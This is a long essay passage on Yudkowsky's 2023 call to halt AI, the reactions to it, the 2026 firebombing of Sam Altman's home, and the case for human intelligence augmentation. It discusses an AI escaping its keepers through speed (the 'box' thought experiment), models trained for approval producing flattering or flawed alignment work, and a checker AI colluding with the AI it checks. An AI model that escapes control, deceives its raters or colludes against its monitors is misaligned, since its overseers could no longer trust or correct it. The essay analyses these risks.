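The article reached the White House within a day. At the press briefing on 30 March, a reporter asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means…* (Asher, 2023) identifies him as Peter Doocy of Fox News. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, replied that the administration had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October and was working on a government-wide approach.

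Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records laughter. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. Jean-Pierre used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times during the exchange and ended by thanking him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", an American journalist detained in Russia. Doocy did not mention the treaty or the airstrikes, so the administration gave no view on either.

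The trade press reported Yudkowsky's comments about airstrikes. Data Center Dynamics used his own words in its headline, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. AI Magazine wrote in *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* that "we may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity". Mike Solana, who runs the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, gave a hostile version in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, describing the idea as a suggestion by "AI doomers" that "we start bombing data centers".

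Yudkowsky has complained about such paraphrases ever since. He says that TIME gave him one day to write the article, that he chose the wording carefully, and that he never used the words "bombing datacenters". His objection to the verb is weak, because an airstrike on a building is a bombing in ordinary English. But Solana's wording leaves out the treaty and the rogue state, so a reader cannot tell whether Yudkowsky was proposing a military policy or urging people to take up arms.

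Some people who build AI were offended by a different passage, in which Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers expected a catastrophe and carried on because others would continue without them. One developer replied that people in the field did not believe the forecast and worked on AI because they thought it would do good. Another participant answered that AI researchers in surveys often put the probability of extinction or a similar disaster at a few percent, and that this should trouble them too.

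AI safety supporters disagreed about whether the article would alienate the public. Some feared that they would lose credibility with people who took the risk seriously but still wanted to use AI, and that the field would look foolish if years passed without a disaster. Others argued that a radical demand makes moderate ones easier to accept. One of the worried supporters became more hopeful within days, after seeing how much attention the article was getting.

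Another supporter sent the article to four friends who had no connection with the field. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts and favoured slowing development drastically. Another wanted safeguards and thought the article overwrought. Because all four were friends of one supporter, their answers cannot show how the article affected public opinion.

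### The book and a wider audience

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, came out in September 2025 and brought the argument more attention than the article had. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described it as an instant bestseller and listed admirers as different as the television host Whoopi Goldberg, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress. This is their own account, from a post offering free copies of the book, and it naturally dwells on praise. The wider attention included a profile of Yudkowsky by Kevin Roose in The New York Times in September 2025, a video by Senator Bernie Sanders in March 2026 and the film *The AI Doc*.

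Among the book's critics, Barnett and colleagues complained that people who predicted doom had no standard argument and no single text that an opponent could answer. The complaint has some force against a movement whose members give different reasons for the same fear, but less against Yudkowsky, who had by then set out his case at book length. One reader responded that Yudkowsky had anticipated the critics' insistence on empirical evidence in his early essays.

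Yudkowsky writes that politicians sponsoring a national ban on new data centres, to last until the country had sensible regulations, asked for his opinion of the proposal. He told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. Yudkowsky was amazed that it was plausible he had influenced them, though the order of events does not prove that he did.

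### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The charge of violence returned after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, early on 10 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. The police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he was opposed to AI. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that officers found a manifesto in favour of killing AI executives and investors, and that he has pleaded not guilty.

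In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Garry Tan, who heads the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, blamed the movement, calling the attack the predictable result of an ideology built from manifestos, online posts and "books predicting certain extinction". He described the suspect as a member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. PauseAI denies this. It told The Decoder that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement (*Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears*, 2026). A second group, Stop AI, also condemned the attack and said he had never belonged to it (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

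Tan's accusation is about the forecast of extinction more than the airstrike clause, so correcting the misquotations does not answer it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a milder version from someone who thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but who said the community has to keep working to prevent radicalisation because people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. Altman asked for calmer "rhetoric and tactics".

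Yudkowsky replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a person who accepts his forecast has no reason to attack anyone, because violence would not help. He argued that if a chief executive refused to continue, the board would appoint another, and if a company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. In his view, only a rule that applies everywhere could stop superintelligence, and no individual can impose one. He wrote that believing your child has cancer is no reason to kill puppies, however sure you are of the diagnosis. He also argued that a madman's possible reaction should not decide what people may say about a danger to everyone. He wished Altman a life without fear of "fire in the night".

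Several readers who agreed with his conclusion thought this argument too weak. One pointed out that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but Altman has some influence on AI, so an attacker might believe he was delaying it. Another reader, arguing for local restrictions on AI, thought that closing a leading laboratory could delay AI by months. Others wanted him to say simply that terrorism is wrong. According to one of them, when people asked Yudkowsky whether he would approve of terrorism that worked, he denied having said that he would and linked to his old essay arguing that, among humans, the end does not justify the means. That essay is a better answer to Tan because it does not depend on predicting what an attack would achieve.

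Yudkowsky also claimed that nonviolent movements are statistically more successful and that violent ones lose public sympathy. One reader cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news stories about protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Peaceful protest raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest changed it by −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The results support his advice to protest peacefully, but not his claim that violence loses public sympathy.

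## The later interviews and the case for making humans smarter

On 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published his article, Yudkowsky appeared on the podcast of the AI researcher Lex Fridman. The episode, *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, lasts more than three hours, with almost an hour on how AGI might kill everyone. Yudkowsky also told Fridman why he did not expect AI to solve the alignment problem. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him on 6 April and got him to say what people should do with the time a halt would give them.

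### What GPT-4 changed

Yudkowsky told Fridman that GPT-4 was "maybe just barely a general intelligence", and that he had not expected AI to reach this stage so gradually. He had expected several more discoveries on the scale of the transformer, followed by one that produced something clearly general. Instead, he said, OpenAI had probably used much the same design as GPT-3 with 20 times as much computation. He told Patel that GPT-4 had in some ways gone beyond what he thought the method could achieve, and that he did not know what GPT-5 would be like.

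This fits his view that nobody can calculate in advance when AI will become dangerous. But gradual progress also lets developers study weaker systems first, which makes it less plausible that a lab would cross a threshold without noticing, as he had described on Bankless. Yudkowsky instead saw gradual progress as a reason to call for a halt before GPT-5.

### The box and the slow aliens

To explain how a machine could defeat its makers, Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being shut in a box connected to the internet of an alien world. The aliens think far more slowly than he does, and he wants to change how they run their world. The example uses speed because anyone can picture having more time, while most people can't picture a mind smarter than any human. If Fridman thought a thousand times faster than the aliens, for instance, each of their days would give him almost three years to study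 their computers and plan an escape.

So a prisoner could win through speed alone, without any idea his keepers couldn't have had themselves. Whether he would want to harm them is a separate question. One listener objected that making the keepers aliens quietly assumes a difference in values, and suggested instead putting the mathematician John von Neumann in the box, in a world of slow humans. The listener doubted that even an army of von Neumanns would try to kill everyone. The objection is fair, and to answer it Yudkowsky needs his other arguments about what AI would want. The thought experiment is also awkward for his own proposal, because the prisoner is human, which suggests that a human mind running at high speed might be dangerous too.

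### Training for approval

Yudkowsky also told Fridman why he doubted that AI could do alignment research for its developers. Developers train a model partly by having people rate its answers and making highly rated answers more likely. This rewards whatever the raters approve of, which matches the truth only when they can recognise it. He thought raters could not recognise it in alignment research. A model asked for a safe design would learn to produce a convincing one, and a more capable model would be better at finding flawed proposals that raters accept.

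At a panel in January 2026, the philosopher Max More complained that chatbots had become more flattering, according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). Training for approval could well produce flattery, but More's remark was casual, and users who notice a chatbot flattering them might still miss a flaw in an alignment proposal.

Much depends on how easily people can check an AI's work. One of Fridman's listeners pointed out that an AI asked for the cube root of 148,877 will earn approval only if it answers 53, because anyone can check that by multiplying. The same listener imagined the Wright brothers getting half an explanation of lift from an AI. They would have learned from their experiments that something was missing, and they could have asked again. Such checks work for systems too weak to do much harm, but Yudkowsky is concerned with the first system strong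 enough to prevent a second experiment.

Another listener thought Yudkowsky was contradicting himself. Yudkowsky says humans could solve alignment given enough time, and the listener argued that because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, humans should also be able to check an AI's solution. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely feels right. They compare these researchers to alchemists who were sure they were close to turning lead into gold. Yudkowsky wants to make humans smarter because he thinks the problem lies in people's ability to check solutions.

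Developers might instead use one AI to check another. In an August 2023 debate with Yudkowsky, the programmer George Hotz said he expected rival AIs to fight each other, while Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently intelligent ones would find a way to cooperate. If Yudkowsky is right, the checker might side with the AI it was supposed to check.

### What the halt was for

Patel objected that millions of GPUs would still exist after a halt, and that the developers who agreed to stop would probably be the ones who took the danger most seriously. He asked what the plan was after that, and whether waiting a few years would solve alignment. Yudkowsky said it would not, and that a sane planet would "shut it all down and work on human intelligence enhancement". That goal was also why his article had considered exempting AI trained only on biology.

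Yudkowsky did not think making humans smarter was likely to work. He called it a "Hail Mary pass" and still expected everyone to die. He doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people to grow up. A quicker possibility was neurofeedback, in which people in an MRI scanner watch a signal from their own brains. For example, a light might come on whenever they reasoned backwards from what they wanted to be true, and they might learn to do it less. Scientists might also slice and scan a brain, simulate it on a computer, and then upgrade the simulation or run it faster. He called such uploads "quite dangerous" but thought they lacked the "utter lethality" of AI.

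Yudkowsky trusted augmented humans more than machines because augmentation begins with minds very like our own, and many people are already kind in the way one would want. Patel replied that language models also start from something human, since they learn from human text. Yudkowsky answered that an actor who plays a character does not become that character. A model trained to predict everyone on the internet has to switch between all of them, so he thought whatever did the predicting would be unlike any of them.

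Patel accepted that something alien might be going on inside a model, but he pointed out that being wary is different from saying there is no hope. Yudkowsky had just said that even if training on human text made an aligned AI ten times likelier, the odds would be "0% instead of 0%". He admitted that part of his reasoning about how such a mind would develop was not airtight. The comparison with actors is a reason to doubt that a model is what it appears to be, but it cannot justify a probability that close to zero. Yudkowsky could still prefer augmentation without that estimate, because the preference depends only on the weaker claim that people are a safer starting point.

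Yudkowsky has kept returning to the idea. In 2025 the podcaster Daniel Faggella interviewed him for a series on governing AGI and titled the episode *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. By then he and Soares considered augmentation the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown, though they were very unsure it would work. At the January 2026 panel he said he had "some hope" for it. He argued that people can tell whether they have succeeded in making a friendly human smarter, whereas a young AI that says the right things may not stay friendly once it is far more capable. He also described a cautious way to use uploads, in which a hundred "extremely paranoid" ones could modify one of the group, watch what happened, and proceed from there.

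### How much embryo selection could add

The only genetic route that parents can already use is embryo selection. A clinic creates several embryos by IVF, and a company reads their DNA and gives each a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. With ten embryos, the best one is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of the group, so the expected gain is

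gain = 1.54 × s,

where s is the spread (standard deviation) in IQ points that the score predicts among siblings.

The latest published estimate of that spread comes from researchers whose score is part of a commercial product. They compared siblings in one British and one American dataset. After correcting for the unreliability of the tests, they found that a score one standard deviation higher went with 0.448 standard deviations more intelligence, or 6.7 IQ points, since IQ has a standard deviation of 15. Siblings have about half the genetic variance of the general population, and therefore about 0.71 times the spread. That makes s about 4.8 points, and the expected gain from ten embryos about 7.3 points.

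The correction for unreliable tests makes a large difference. Without it, the gain would be about 5.8 points, close to the 6-point ceiling in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which assumed the best predictor that could be built from common genetic data. The correction is reasonable, since parents care more about ability than about the score on a short test. But the researchers kept their exact method secret for commercial reasons, so nobody else can verify how well their score predicts. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting their paper for this reason.

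Each additional embryo helps less. Choosing from twenty would add about 8.9 IQ points, and choosing from a thousand about 15, but even ten healthy embryos is optimistic for most couples. For comparison, a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average when they retake a test after 30 days.

Yudkowsky and Soares envision much larger gains, enough to produce researchers "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or von Neumann. Embryo selection cannot produce such people, though it could make very bright people more common. If every child gained 7.3 IQ points and the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 170.

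Going further would take repeated rounds of selection or many simultaneous edits to the genome. In *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, TsviBT (2025) judges several such methods plausible within two decades. TsviBT says the bottleneck has shifted from the polygenic score to getting an engineered cell into the right epigenetic state, the chemical settings that control which genes are active, so that it can grow into a healthy baby. In the discussion under *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a commenter whose company works on gene editing says that one promising project on this step lacks the $4 million it needs for tests on primates. The commenter also claims that existing human variants add up to a predicted IQ of around 1700, though predictions that far outside the range of people who have ever lived are not very informative. The commenter concedes that a body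 might not support even 300 without other changes.

### Whether there would be time

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the United States and China agree to slow down and spend a cautious decade on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 (Rodriguez and Cox). A child conceived now would be 13 that year, so even this ambitious agreement would end before the first of these children left school.

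The 30 years that Yudkowsky suggested in TIME would be just long enough for gene-edited children to grow up and work on the problem. The gene-editing commenter thinks that exceptionally intelligent and healthy children could be five to eight years away. If it took seven, the first would turn 20 in year 27, leaving three years to learn the field and solve a problem that no one else had solved. Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait, which is why the commenter turned to them in 2023. Neurofeedback is one such method, but Yudkowsky mentioned it only as something to try.

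Yudkowsky and Soares accept that augmentation is too slow to compete with AI companies. They write that it is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that even augmented researchers would need years or decades without a race. They want the shutdown first, and they say that people who dislike augmentation can still support it. Putting the shutdown first answers the charge that they are relying on smarter children to arrive in time, but their timeline means that a halt of 10 or 15 years would do little for their preferred plan.

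Some readers doubt that making humans smarter is necessary. One argued that alignment is a young field with a small budget, and that more time and money might be enough. Another liked Yudkowsky's diagnosis that people are overconfident, but thought an organisation devoted to getting things right the first time could correct much of it without changing anyone's brain. Both proposals could start on the first day of a halt, and trying them would show whether ordinary researchers can make progress before anyone has to rely on enhanced ones.

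### Side effects

Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), TsviBT, who works on augmentation, calls this objection valid and gives several replies. One is the reversal test. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent would probably reduce it. But a critic can reject the first premise, since less intelligent people might never have built modern AI.

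TsviBT's stronger reply is that safe AI takes more understanding than unsafe AI, because developers can learn to make a system powerful by trial and error but may get only one chance to make it safe. Greater intelligence should therefore help safety more than capabilities. Smarter researchers might also see the danger themselves, although TsviBT admits that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs. A halt would weaken the objection while it lasted but not remove it, because someone clever enough to find a much more efficient training method could make a secret project easier to hide.

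Augmentation might change people's values as well as their abilities. Yudkowsky warned Patel that breeders who select for one trait get others that come with it, and that people bred to be nicer than anyone in history would turn out strange. To address this, he and Soares later proposed starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and modestly, and putting them in a well-designed institution. The study that produced the 0.448 figure found mostly favourable associations between its score and 20 psychological traits in American children, including fewer symptoms of ADHD. This is reassuring about gains of a few points within the normal range, but it is not evidence about minds beyond Einstein's, and still less about uploads, which could copy themselves as well as think faster.

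Another worry is that an enhanced person with an IQ of 200 would be no better able than anyone else to control a far smarter AI. A reader replied that the aim is to design an AI whose motives make control unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares share that aim, which limits how much smarter the researchers need to become, since they would have to understand a superintelligence well enough to build it but not match its intelligence.

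Access is already unequal. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticises a company that charges $5,999 for embryo "optimization", and D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, writes that some families are buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot buy. Ancestry is a barrier as well as price. The commercial score is about 66% as strong in African Americans as in European Americans, and about 59% as strong in East Asian Americans, because its makers developed it using data from people of European ancestry.

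TsviBT thinks augmentation would make society safer if it were widely available, because the majority could then restrain the few who want to build dangerous AI. If only a small group had it, that group might escape everyone else's control. Yudkowsky and Soares write of just such a small group, "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses". They agree that people are right to worry about a power grab and that preventing one might not be easy. A small team would be quicker to create than a smarter population, but everyone else would have to trust it with a technology they could not check for themselves.
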